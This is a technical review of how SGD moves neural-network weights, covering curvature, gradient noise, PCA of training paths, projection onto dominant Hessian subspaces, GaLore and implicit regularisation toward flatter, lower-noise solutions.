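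Kühn and Rosenow tested this on an image network with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Over another 20 epochs, they recorded the weights' movement along the 5,000 sharpest Hessian eigenvectors and subtracted the steady drift still present. The variances followed the predicted pattern, with an exponent of 1.08 below the crossover, where the theory predicts 1. A larger, more modern network gave similar results. Over longer windows, however, the drift was no longer straight, which could raise the measured variance along flat directions.

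Kühn and Rosenow attribute the disagreement with Feng and Tu to PCA, which can produce artefacts when the recorded path has limited length. PCA directions are computed from the path they are used to describe, whereas Hessian eigenvectors depend only on the loss. Feng and Tu also reportedly found that movement persists longer along sharper directions. Kühn and Rosenow instead found that the persistence time is constant below the crossover and falls with increasing curvature above it, as their theory predicts.

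Gross and colleagues derive an inverse relation between variance and flatness from a different source, the interaction between layers. They find no such relation in a one-layer linear network trained on random Gaussian inputs with noisy targets, because the loss is effectively equally flat in all directions, even though the weights can vary more in some than in others. In a two-layer network, each layer's weights affect how strongly the loss responds to changes in the other's, and this coupling produces the inverse relation. Their derivation covers only linear networks with fewer weights than an exact fit to the data would need, so it does not establish that the relation arose this way in Feng and Tu's network.

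For SGD on a fixed dataset, the short-run calculation and Kühn and Rosenow's theory both support the idea that the weights wander more along noisier directions, at least among the flatter ones. Neither supports a dependence as strong as the one Feng and Tu measured. The dispute is about wandering near a minimum late in training, but the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning also includes drift. In Feng and Tu's experiment, drift was large enough to dominate the first component.

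### Random walks also look low-dimensional

Feng and Tu also concluded that training takes place in a low-dimensional space. Even without the drifting first component, more than 90% of the variance was in the first 35 principal components, out of 2,500 dimensions. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) that a random walk with no preferred direction also has most of its variance in a few principal components.

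They prove that for a long walk in far more dimensions than it has steps, the kth principal component accounts for a share

6/(π²k²)

of the variance. The first component has about 60%, and the first twelve together have about 95%. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

This happens because each position in a random walk is the sum of all the steps before it, so nearby positions are similar and most of the variation comes from slow movement from one end of the path to the other. The first component captures the slowest part of that movement, and later components capture faster and smaller swings. In a second walk with the same kind of noise, the first component would again account for about 60% of the variance but would point in an almost perpendicular direction. Comparing repeated runs is therefore one way to tell a preferred direction from an artefact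 of PCA.

By this formula, the second to thirty-fifth components of a random walk hold about 96% of the variance that remains after the first, so Feng and Tu's figure of just over 90% does not indicate unusual concentration. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes many more dimensions than steps, whereas their window covered about 12,000 steps, more than the number of weights they analysed. The formula still worked well in a simulation with 1,000 steps, 1,000 dimensions and noise of unequal strength in different directions. The variance of Feng and Tu's later components does fall somewhat faster than a random walk's. Between the 20th and 200th components, it is roughly proportional to rank to the power −2.6, compared with −2 in the formula.

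Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a random walk pulled toward the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss behaves like a free random walk at first, then stays at a roughly constant distance from the minimum, and the variances of its leading principal components become more equal. If the bowl has both sharp and flat directions but the noise is equally strong in all of them, the flat directions eventually dominate the leading components. High variance along a principal component therefore doesn't prove that the gradient variance in that direction is high.

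They also compared the formula with the training of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. They trained it for 150,000 steps and projected its path onto 30,000 random dimensions before applying PCA. The variances of the components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially near the end of training. A random walk with steady drift would produce this pattern. The path of a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 looked more like a walk in a bowl by the middle of training.

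A few principal components can therefore account for most of a path's variance even when none of them has any special relation to the loss or the data. Such concentration in a fine-tuning path would support the claim that SGD favours a few directions only if it exceeded that of a random walk.

### Learning rates that are too large for some examples

In the calculation above, every step is small enough that the weights approach the minimum smoothly. *Direction Matters* studies a "moderate" learning rate, which is small enough for the average loss but too large for the loss on some individual examples. It finds a difference between SGD and full-batch gradient descent that is not caused by accumulated random noise.

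The simplest case has two weights and two training examples, and each example's loss depends only on its own weight. The average loss has curvature 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Each example's loss has twice that curvature along its axis, because averaging over two examples halves it.

With a learning rate of 0.275, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by −0.1 along the sharp axis and by 0.725 along the flat one, so the sharp error disappears first. SGD uses the examples one at a time, and each epoch multiplies the sharp error by −1.2 and the flat error by 0.45. It therefore overshoots by more and more along the sharp axis while it fits the flat one. If both errors start at 0.6, after ten epochs the sharp error is about 3.7 in size and the flat error about 0.0002.

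The learning rate then drops to 0.025, and the error along the sharp axis begins to shrink by 20% per epoch. If training stops before that error becomes tiny, it makes up nearly all of the remaining error.

The general theorem covers linear regression with far more weights than examples, randomly oriented inputs and noiseless targets. The initial learning rate must be too large for the sharpest example but not for the others. If SGD runs long enough at this rate and the rate is then lowered suitably, the remaining error lies almost entirely along the sharpest direction, with high probability. For gradient descent, and for SGD with a small learning rate throughout, the remaining error lies along the flattest direction that the data can affect.

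*Direction Matters* describes this as SGD converging "along the large eigenvalue directions". The phrase describes where the remaining error lies, not where the weights have moved most. In this setting, SGD fits the sharpest direction last. Its individual steps along that direction can be large, but they mostly cancel out.

When training stops early, the direction of the remaining error affects the test loss. For a given training loss, an error along a sharp direction is shorter than one along a flat direction, and in this model the test loss depends only on the error's length. SGD with a moderate learning rate therefore comes close to the lowest possible test loss for that training loss. Gradient descent's test loss is higher by a factor close to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

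Evidence from neural networks is limited to one experiment with 2,000 clothing images and a five-layer network, averaged over ten runs. SGD with a moderate learning rate approached its final solution along a sharper direction than the alternatives did, and it also had the highest test accuracy. The proofs do not cover nonlinear models. They also depend on when the learning rate drops, since a long final phase at a low rate would remove the error along sharp directions and leave any that remained along flat ones.

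### How long fine-tuning is

A single fine-tuning run can be long for some directions and short for others. For plain gradient descent, a run of T steps is short along any direction with curvature below about 1/(ηT). Training is unstable along directions with curvature above 2/η, so a run of 1,000 steps is short along every direction with curvature below about 1/2,000 of that limit.

If curvature falls off as quickly in language models as in the image networks described earlier, most directions are probably this flat, while the sharpest few have had time to settle. But none of the measurements of wandering above comes from a language model. Finding out which directions have settled would require the curvatures, learning rate and number of steps from the same fine-tuning run.

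Even along directions where the run is short, noise need not determine the update, because steady drift eventually outgrows a random walk. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset also has the cancellation that Kühn and Rosenow describe. By the end of a complete epoch of plain SGD, the noise along very flat directions should have nearly cancelled if the gradients changed little during the epoch. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as training proceeds, so the noise from sampling those answers need not sum to zero.

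AdamW's rescaling of steps changes the comparison again. If it divided the step along each direction by s, the typical size of the noise there, the long-run variance would be about ηs/(2λ). With s² = λ, this is larger along flat directions. In the table's example, the variance after 100 steps would be about 0.0016 along the sharp direction and 0.0091 along the flat one. In the long run, the values would be about 0.0016 and 0.05. The real AdamW rescales individual weights, not Hessian eigenvectors, so its effect would be less clear-cut. Still, the example shows that weights can vary less along a direction with high gradient variance than along one with low gradient variance, even in a short run.

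## Training inside and outside the high-curvature directions

Most of SGD's movement along sharply curved directions cancels out once the weights are near a minimum. But much of training happens away from a minimum, where steps along those directions might still be the ones that lower the loss.

### The case for a tiny subspace

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained image classifiers with SGD and computed the gradient and the Hessian over the whole training set during training. They measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lay in the Hessian's dominant subspace, which they took to have one dimension per class. In a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, this fraction began small and soon rose close to 1. The MNIST network has about 90,000 weights, yet nearly all of its gradient came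 to lie in ten dimensions.

Hessian eigenvectors take a lot of computation to find, so for a wider range of cases they used a less demanding measure, the cosine between the gradient g and the product Hg. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 late in training, across runs that included one with the Adam optimiser and some on random labels. They roughly estimated that the cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector in the dominant subspace and near zero for a random vector in the whole space. This evidence is weaker than the direct measurement, because the cosine is exactly 1 whenever the gradient lies along a single eigenvector with positive curvature, even a nearly flat one.

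The dominant subspace, spanned by the ten eigenvectors with the highest curvature, also changed slowly. After about the first hundred steps, it stayed largely the same for hundreds of steps or more, even when the individual eigenvectors rotated within it. The span of the next ten eigenvectors changed substantially over similar periods.

From these two findings, Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen in a tiny subspace. To a first approximation, a small step −ηg lowers the loss by η times the squared length of the gradient g. If nearly all of that squared length lies in the dominant subspace, a step that uses only the dominant part should lower the loss almost as much. They stated that the linear approximation must hold, which is a demanding condition in directions where the loss curves sharply. The argument also covers only a single step, so it leaves open whether a long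 series of such steps would keep making progress.

### Removing part of every step

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) trained with ordinary SGD until a running average of the overlap passed 0.95, then switched to one of two modified algorithms. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each batch gradient in the dominant subspace, and Bulk-SGD keeps only the part outside it. Overlap here is a ratio of lengths, so 0.95 means that about 90% of the gradient's squared length lies in the dominant subspace.

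For their three main tasks, all small, Song and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-layer transformer to classify 1,000 sentences as positive or negative. The dominant subspace had ten dimensions for the image tasks and two for the sentence task, and they recomputed it at every step of Dom-SGD.

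Under Dom-SGD the training loss stopped falling, and in long runs it slowly rose. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, even though it discards most of each gradient. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and about 69% for the transformer. Dom-SGD also stalled with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image networks. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same contrast when several workers train separate copies of a network and periodically average them.

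Song and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved after the switch. Under Dom-SGD the distance stayed small and levelled off, while under SGD and Bulk-SGD it kept growing at similar rates. This is the most direct evidence against the second link in the argument, the claim that the net displacement of the weights lies along the directions where gradient energy is concentrated, though it is not quite conclusive because they measured the displacement's length and not its overlap with the dominant subspace.

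The overlap depended on noise. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, the overlap immediately fell almost to zero, and when they made the opposite switch, it jumped close to 1. The two algorithms' gradients therefore pointed in almost perpendicular directions. Yet with the same starting weights and learning rate, the algorithms followed similar paths, staying much closer to each other than to their starting point.

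Smaller batches raised the overlap with the dominant subspace, as one would expect if noise is the cause. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch gradient descent also raised it. High overlap therefore doesn't require gradient noise to be concentrated in that subspace.

### A valley with two weights

Song and colleagues explain these results with a loss that has only two weights:

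L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

The loss L has curvature 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so it is a long valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently toward the origin. There are two training examples, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and SGD picks one at random for each step.

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a start at (1, 1), each step removes on average 10% of x but only 0.01% of y. After about 50 steps x is close to zero, but y needs almost 7,000 steps to halve. Noise keeps x fluctuating around zero. When y reaches 0.5, the two examples' slopes along x are 50 above and 50 below their average, so the long-run variance formula gives a typical size of about 0.011 for x.

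At the point (0.01, 0.5) the mean gradient is (10, 0.5), and its x component is 99.9% of its length. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the loss and y for 0.125, so moving x all the way to zero would still leave most of the loss. Dom-SGD can't even do that, because new noise pushes x away from zero about as fast as the slope pulls it back. Full-batch gradient descent has no such noise, so by this stage its x is practically zero and its gradient points along y.

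In this example, the mean gradient depends on the noise. Song and colleagues report the overlap of the mean gradient, but noise causes that overlap, because random steps carry the weights a little way up the walls and the mean gradient then points back down. A large mean gradient along some direction therefore doesn't guarantee any net movement of the weights in that direction.

Movement along x does noticeably reduce the loss when the learning rate drops. At y = 0.5, the noise adds about 0.066 to the average loss. Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers this to about 0.006 within a few hundred steps, through a movement of about 0.01 along x. The experiments used constant learning rates, so they don't show how much of the final loss reduction in ordinary training comes from reduced noise in sharp directions.

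A training run can be low-dimensional while avoiding the noisy directions. Song and colleagues point to earlier work by Li and colleagues, who trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 within 15 dimensions and lost no test accuracy. Li's team found those dimensions by applying PCA to a training path. In the two-weight example, the path runs nearly straight along the y axis after the first 50 steps. PCA would pick out a direction close to that axis, along which curvature and gradient noise are both lowest.

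Extending this account from two weights to a network remains a conjecture, which Song and colleagues call "one plausible explanation". A different toy model, from Gur-Ari and colleagues, supports the original idea. It is a two-class problem in which all examples of a class are identical. In this model, the loss is exactly flat in every direction outside the dominant subspace, including along the valley floor, so the gradient always lies in that subspace and all learning takes place there.

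### Overlap without noise

At large learning rates, full-batch gradient descent also develops high overlap, but for a different reason. When the curvature λ along a direction reaches 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ in the earlier calculation is −1, and the weights jump back and forth between the valley's walls. In the two-weight example, this happens at a learning rate of 0.002. If the weights start at (0.01, 0.5), x alternates between 0.01 and −0.01. The overlap stays at or above 99.75% of the squared length, even though each pair of consecutive steps along x cancels exactly.

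Training tends to bring networks to this condition. Under full-batch training with a large learning rate, the largest curvature rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays near that value, a state known as the edge of stability. The jumps don't grow without limit because the oscillation lowers the curvature, which can't happen with a quadratic loss, whose curvature is fixed. In the MNIST network with a learning rate of 0.1, the overlap rose sharply as the largest curvature reached 2/η = 20.

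Here too, full-batch gradient descent stopped making progress when its updates were projected onto the dominant subspace, and it did as well as before when the dominant part was removed. SGD with a large learning rate combines both causes, noise and oscillation, and Dom-SGD then made the loss rise. Updates with momentum or Adam overlapped less with the dominant subspace, because both methods lengthen steps in the bulk relative to steps in the dominant subspace. Projecting these updates onto the dominant subspace still stopped progress.

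### When a step helps and when it hurts

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* works out the conditions on the learning rate for a quadratic loss with any number of weights. Suppose SGD moves only within some set of Hessian eigenvectors. Let c be the weights' position along an eigenvector, measured from the minimum, λ the curvature and κ² the variance of the batch gradient. The expected change in loss from one step is

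−η Σλ²c² + ½η² Σλ(λ²c² + κ²),

where the sums run over the chosen eigenvectors. The first term is the progress that Gur-Ari and colleagues had in mind. The second is the cost of overshooting and of noise, both of which curvature magnifies. The step lowers the loss on average only if

η < 2Σλ²c² / Σλ(λ²c² + κ²).

At the point (0.01, 0.5) in the two-weight example, this limit is about 0.00008 for steps along x and 0.4 for steps along y. The learning rate of 0.0001 is between the two, so an average step along x raises the loss by about 0.003, while an average step along y lowers it by about 0.000025. The small decreases along y add up, but the increase along x doesn't, because at a slightly larger x the slope is strong enough to balance the noise.

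A second threshold, the critical step size, determines whether the overlap rises or falls. For two weights without noise, it is 2/(λ₁ + λ₂), or about 0.002 in the example. When η is below this value, the x part of the gradient shrinks faster than the y part. Noise lowers the threshold, especially as the weights approach the valley floor. At (0.01, 0.5), the paper's formula gives about 0.00008. If the overlap is already extremely high, it falls on average at any step size.

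A run that starts far from the minimum and keeps a constant learning rate therefore has two phases. At first the learning rate is below the critical step size, and the overlap falls as the weights slide down the walls. Later the critical step size drops below the learning rate, and the overlap rises and settles near a fixed level. In simulations with 500 weights, that level moved closer to 1 as the gap between dominant and bulk curvature widened.

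The formula for the final level also shows that concentrated noise raises the overlap. Suppose the learning rate is small, one direction has curvature 1,000, and a thousand others have curvature 1. If noise is equally strong in all of them, the long-run overlap is the sharp direction's share of the total curvature, which is 50%. If noise variance is proportional to curvature, the overlap is the sharp direction's share of the sum of the squared curvatures, about 99.9%. In this second case, the weights eventually vary by the same amount along every direction, as the earlier calculation showed, but almost all of the gradient lies along the sharp one.

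This theory holds the Hessian and the noise covariance fixed, so it can't describe how curvature rises during training or responds to oscillation. The proofs take the limit of infinitely many weights, with the dominant subspace keeping a fixed share of the dimensions. That share was a tenth in the simulations, whereas a ten-class network has about ten dominant directions among tens of thousands or more. The theory explains Dom-SGD's failure by a range of learning rates in which dominant steps hurt and bulk steps help. This range exists only while the overlap is below a critical value, and late in training the overlap can settle above it. The explanation therefore applies while the loss is still well above its final level, as it was when Song and colleagues switched algorithms.

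### Rescaling the two parts

If the bulk part of each step reduces the loss and the dominant part limits the learning rate, enlarging the bulk part and shrinking the dominant part should speed up training. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, found that this works for a while and then tends to fail.

A fully connected network trained with Bulk-SGD from the start on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, at a learning rate of 0.01, reached a test accuracy of 38% to 40%, depending on the settings, compared with about 40% for ordinary SGD. At a learning rate of 0.1, several runs diverged. Accuracy at that rate was 20% to 33% with the 20 sharpest directions removed, compared with 41% for SGD.

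Rising curvature appears to be the cause. Under SGD the largest eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, but under Bulk-SGD they kept rising, and the gradients grew with them. Song and colleagues had already noticed that Dom-SGD lowers the largest curvature and that Bulk-SGD raises it faster than SGD does. So the steps along sharp directions seem to keep the weights in regions where the rest of training is stable, even though they reduce the loss little by themselves.

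Zakarin and Singh also varied when they switched algorithms. When they switched an MNIST network to Dom-SGD at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50, then stalled. Bulk-SGD was slower than Dom-SGD during this early period. The two-weight valley behaves the same way, since its first 50 steps mostly descend along x. Later in training, Bulk-SGD reduced the loss more than Dom-SGD did, and from most switching points it reached a lower training loss than SGD.

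Lower training loss did not always bring better test accuracy. When the bulk and dominant parts were scaled separately, larger bulk steps gave the lowest training losses, but the best test accuracies came with relatively more weight on the dominant part. In a preliminary test on the full MNIST dataset, Song and colleagues found that Bulk-SGD about matched SGD's test accuracy.

The closest evidence on language models comes from *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In a transformer with two million weights, scaling the dominant part by factors from 0.1 to 3 hardly changed training speed, although larger factors caused more loss spikes. Tripling the bulk part sped up training considerably, and tripling both parts made training diverge.

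For larger models, they replaced the Hessian with PCA on recent updates, applied block by block, which takes less computation. They reasoned that updates oscillate most along the sharpest directions. In the small transformer, PCA recovered nearly the same two directions as the Hessian. The method then halves the step size along the directions it finds and increases it along all the others. Language models with 72 million and 134 million weights, trained from scratch with the step size in those other directions increased fourfold and twofold respectively, reached the same loss as with well-tuned AdamW in about half as many training steps.

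Zhou and colleagues identified the directions in which updates varied most, moved less along them, and trained faster. This result comes close to reversing the claim that SGD learns along its noisiest directions. However, the comparison changes several things at once, including the underlying optimiser, and the method never fully removes the part of the update along those directions. The method also had to include the normalisation layers, because training diverged without them.

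### Another meaning of "bulk"

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, use "the bulk" for a different subspace, so their report that training confined to it fails does not directly contradict the earlier result. They trained a network with 4,810 weights to recognise digits and calculated how a small change to each initial weight would alter the final weights. Their bulk consists of about 3,000 directions along which a change at the start came through training almost unaltered. Changes along these directions have almost no effect on the network's predictions for digits, though they do affect its output on random noise.

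Training confined to the few sharpest directions made no progress, while training confined to the remaining directions, which Song and colleagues call the bulk, worked about as well as training all the weights. In a network of this size, the bulk would include nearly all of the directions in which training changes the weights. The two findings are consistent if most learning takes place in directions that affect the output but are not among the sharpest few.

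### GaLore

*GaLore* (2024), a method for training large language models, seems to contradict Song and colleagues more seriously. To save memory, it restricts each weight matrix's updates to the leading singular directions of its gradient, and it still trains transformers. If the largest part of the gradient were only a by-product of noise, training this way ought to fail.

For an m × n weight matrix, GaLore takes the singular value decomposition of the current gradient G and collects its first r left singular vectors in an m × r matrix P. As *Fira* (2024) describes it, the method then computes the smaller matrix PᵀG, applies an Adam-style rule to it, and multiplies the result by P to get the step. Adam stores two numbers for every entry of its input matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix and r = 100, projection reduces the stored numbers from 2,000,000 to 200,000, plus 100,000 for P.

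This still leaves a subspace far larger than the dominant subspace. P fixes 100 output patterns, but each can combine with any input pattern, so the steps can point anywhere in a space of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 dimensions. Even with r = 1, the subspace for this one matrix would have 1,000 dimensions, whereas Song and colleagues allowed only two or ten for an entire network.

GaLore also chooses its directions by the size of the gradient, not by curvature. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) chooses similarly among Hessian eigenvectors, keeping the fewest that hold a given share of the gradient's energy, whatever their curvature. Such a rule can pick flat directions when the gradient points along them. On the floor of the two-weight valley it would pick y, but at (0.01, 0.5) it would pick x first and include y only if the subspace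 were large enough.

The same applies to matrices. Suppose a gradient consists of a noisy rank-one pattern of size 10 and a steady rank-one pattern of size 0.5, with perpendicular inputs and outputs. GaLore would keep only the noisy pattern with r = 1, but would keep both with r = 2. GaLore's success is compatible with the failure of Dom-SGD as long as r is large enough to include the smaller patterns needed for progress. *Fira* argues that losing the part of the gradient GaLore discards makes performance worse.

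GaLore also recomputes P from time to time, which can bring in directions that the previous subspace left out. *GaLore 2* (2025) lists the effects of these changes among the method's open questions. Recomputing isn't enough by itself, since Song and colleagues recomputed the dominant subspace at every step and Dom-SGD still stalled. But GaLore's subspace follows the gradient, while the dominant subspace follows the curvature and changes slowly.

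Recomputing P can also raise the rank of the final update. Between two changes of P, the accumulated update has rank at most r. After ten different choices of P with r = 100, the total can have rank 1,000, the maximum for this matrix. LoRA's update, by contrast, stays low-rank however long training lasts. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) stresses that GaLore, unlike LoRA, updates the full weight matrix and uses low-rank structure only to save optimiser memory.

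### The missing test on fine-tuning

None of these projection experiments involved fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Song and colleagues trained a transformer on sentiment from scratch, using 1,000 sentences, and Zhou and colleagues studied language models during pre-training. It is unknown whether alignment training would stall inside the dominant subspace and continue outside it.

Fine-tuning could give a different result from small classifiers. It starts from weights that already suit a closely related loss, and some runs are short, so the early period in which Dom-SGD still makes progress could take up more of the run. On the other hand, fine-tuning usually uses AdamW, and Adam's updates overlap less with the dominant subspace than SGD's do. A useful test would apply both projections from the first step of fine-tuning, with the same optimiser as the unprojected run, and measure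 how much of the net change in the weights lies in the dominant subspace.

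## The slow pull toward weights with less gradient noise

Over long training, SGD tends to leave regions of weight space where the examples' gradients differ strongly and settle where they differ less. The popular claim that SGD favours the directions of largest gradient variance would suggest the opposite.

### From hot water to cold

johnswentworth argued for this bias by analogy with a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. Water molecules hit the grain harder where the water is warm, so it leaves warm regions sooner than cold ones. SGD's path is also roughly a random walk, with larger steps in some places than in others, so the weights should collect where the noise is low. In one dimension, if D(x) is the variance of the random movement per unit of time, the uneven noise acts like an extra drift of −½D′(x), which points toward smaller D.

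Byrnes objected that slower movement doesn't always cause a build-up. Air molecules escape slowly from the gaps in a pile of rocks, yet at constant temperature the air is no denser there than in the rest of the room. He wondered whether it matters if the size of a random step depends on where it starts or where it ends.

A random walker can drift toward the region it leaves less often. Suppose it leaves region A with probability 0.1 at each step and region B with probability 0.4. Crossings in the two directions balance only if the walker spends 80% of its time in A. In the rock pile, molecules enter the gaps as rarely as they leave, so neither region gains. SGD resembles the pollen grain, because the gradients at the current weights determine the likely size of the next random step. Byrnes accepted a reply along these lines. The argument doesn't establish how strong the drift is or what kind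 of network has low gradient noise.

### A penalty on gradient variance

A more exact version comes from following SGD through two batches, with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting weights. The step on the first batch moves the weights, which slightly changes the gradient of the second. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement is

−η(g₁ + g₂) + ½η²∇(g₁·g₂),

up to terms in η³. Two steps of full-batch gradient descent give the same expression with ‖ḡ‖² in place of g₁·g₂, where ḡ is the average of the two gradients. Because g₁·g₂ = ‖ḡ‖² − ¼‖g₁ − g₂‖², SGD makes an additional movement of −⅛η²∇‖g₁ − g₂‖², toward weights where the two batches agree better.

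Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, carried out this calculation for a whole epoch. On average over the order of the batches, SGD ends the epoch close to where gradient flow would end on a modified loss. When the dataset is much larger than a batch, this loss is

L + (η/4)‖ḡ‖² + (η/4B) tr Σ,

where ḡ is again the mean gradient over all the data and tr Σ is the gradient variance summed over all directions. Full-batch gradient descent has the second term too, but the third comes from using batches.

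The pull from the third term points wherever total variance falls fastest. That can be a direction along which the gradients themselves hardly vary.

The derivation keeps terms in (mη)² and drops terms in (mη)³, where m is the number of batches per epoch. It is therefore valid only when mη is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation because m is usually large. It also assumes that training uses each example once per epoch, and it describes the average over batch orders, so individual runs can differ. The expansion breaks down at learning rates close to instability, where the weights oscillate.

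Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, extended the analysis from a complete epoch to any number of steps, with or without repeated examples, as long as every sequence of batches is as likely as its reverse. Their version still drops terms in η³.

*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) points out a complication in the pull toward agreement between successive gradients. Their dot product can grow because they point in more similar directions or because they are longer, and the penalty on gradient size discourages longer gradients.

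Smith and colleagues tested the modified loss on an image network trained on CIFAR-10. At a small learning rate of 1/512, explicitly adding the penalty to the loss raised test accuracy. The best penalty coefficient was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate for training without the penalty. This match is good evidence that the penalty explains much of the benefit of large learning rates in that network.

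### Label noise and the valley floor

A network with more weights than it needs can often fit its training data exactly in many ways, and these zero-loss solutions can form a connected set. Every example's gradient is zero there, so ordinary SGD stops at the first solution it reaches. But if fresh random noise keeps being added to the labels, the weights keep moving along the set.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½h(y)x². This loss is a valley with its floor along x = 0 and walls of curvature h(y). Label-noise SGD adds a random error of +σ or −σ to the target at every step, which gives the batch gradient a variance of σ²h/B along x. The earlier formula for long-run variance then gives x a variance of about ησ²/(2B), however steep the walls are.

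These fluctuations raise the average loss by ησ²h/(4B), which is less where the valley is wide. The weights therefore drift along the floor toward smaller h, by about

η²σ²h′(y)/(4B)

per step. With η = 0.01 and σ, B and h′ all equal to 1, moving one unit takes 40,000 steps. With η = 0.001 it takes 4 million. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes descent into the valley ten times slower, but it makes the drift along the floor a hundred times slower.

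*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proves the local version of this result for general networks with squared loss. A zero-loss solution attracts label-noise SGD only if it is a local minimum, among zero-loss solutions, of the average squared length of the feature gradients. For the loss used here, that average equals the sum of all the curvatures at zero loss and is proportional to the total gradient variance that label noise produces. In this setting, drifting toward flatness is therefore the same as drifting toward less gradient noise.

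Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result beyond the neighbourhood of one solution. They showed that label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus a curvature penalty. At small learning rates, the penalty is ησ²/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures. At larger learning rates, the penalty on a direction grows faster than its curvature. When the curvature is half the stability limit of 2/η, the penalty is 39% higher than the small-learning-rate formula gives, and at 90% of the limit it is about 2.6 times as high.

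*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) shows the timescale most clearly, and its analysis allows noise of any shape. As the learning rate η goes to zero, fluctuations across the valley settle within about 1/η steps, while movement along the floor takes about 1/η² steps to become substantial.

Blanc and colleagues also give an example in which this drift lowers rank. They trained a model of the form X = UUᵀ to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The curvature penalty here is proportional to the sum of X's singular values, and a low sum tends to go with low rank. Training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. Test error also fell to zero with label noise, over a time proportional to 1/η², but stayed high without it.

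The runs started from the identity matrix, which has rank 100. If training recovers the rank-5 matrix exactly, the total update has rank at least 95. A pull toward low-rank weights can therefore produce a high-rank update.

Most training doesn't add noise to the labels. Blanc and colleagues note that label noise is equivalent to having two copies of each example with different labels, and they suggest that data no model can fit exactly might have a similar effect. Supervised fine-tuning data may be like this when similar prompts have different answers. In reinforcement learning, newly sampled answers also keep adding noise. But the proofs about label noise don't cover either case.

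### Simple networks as traps

Gradient noise can also disappear because part of a network has become redundant. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function outputs zero for a zero input, then no training example gives any of these weights a gradient, so SGD leaves them at zero. Similarly, two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and stay identical.

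Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call such sets of weights invariant and show that noise can attract SGD to them, even when the loss would be lower elsewhere. Near an invariant set, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it, so each step multiplies that distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.6 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average distance grows by 10% per step, because the mean gradient step moves the weights away from the set. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so in a typical run it shrinks by about 2% per step. After 1,000 steps it is around a billionth of its starting value. The average keeps growing only because of a few runs in which the factor is 1.6 unusually often.

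Small learning rates weaken this effect. If the factor is 1 + η(a ± b), where a is the outward push and b is the noise, the set attracts the weights only when ηb² is greater than about 2a. With a = 1 and b = 10, this requires a learning rate above about 0.02.

Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a two-layer linear network learning from a noisy low-rank teacher. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, the noise and the starting weights, each singular value of the network's overall matrix evolves separately. Those whose signal in the data is weaker than ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the noise amplitude, collapse to zero. Lowering the learning rate later lets some of them grow again, but this takes longer the closer they have come to zero. The resulting matrix has lower rank and often performs better on test data, because the weak components are mostly noise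 in the training data.

They also looked for collapse in two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and 1,000,000 for ResNet-18, some layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. A layer with many neurons but only a few distinct weight patterns has an approximately low-rank weight matrix. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Batch size had a less regular effect, which fits less well with an explanation based on noise, since smaller batches give noisier gradients.

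Longer training at a high learning rate also left fewer independent neurons, even after training loss and test accuracy levelled off at around 10,000 steps. When the learning rate then dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, networks that had trained longer at the higher rate reached better test accuracy. The timing is consistent with slow collapse, but the experiment doesn't separate collapse from other effects of long training at a high rate.

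### One-way jumps in rank

In deep linear networks with weight decay, SGD can jump from higher rank to lower rank but not back. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* proves this for networks of at least three layers trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The regularised loss has local minima of different ranks, and gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is too high.

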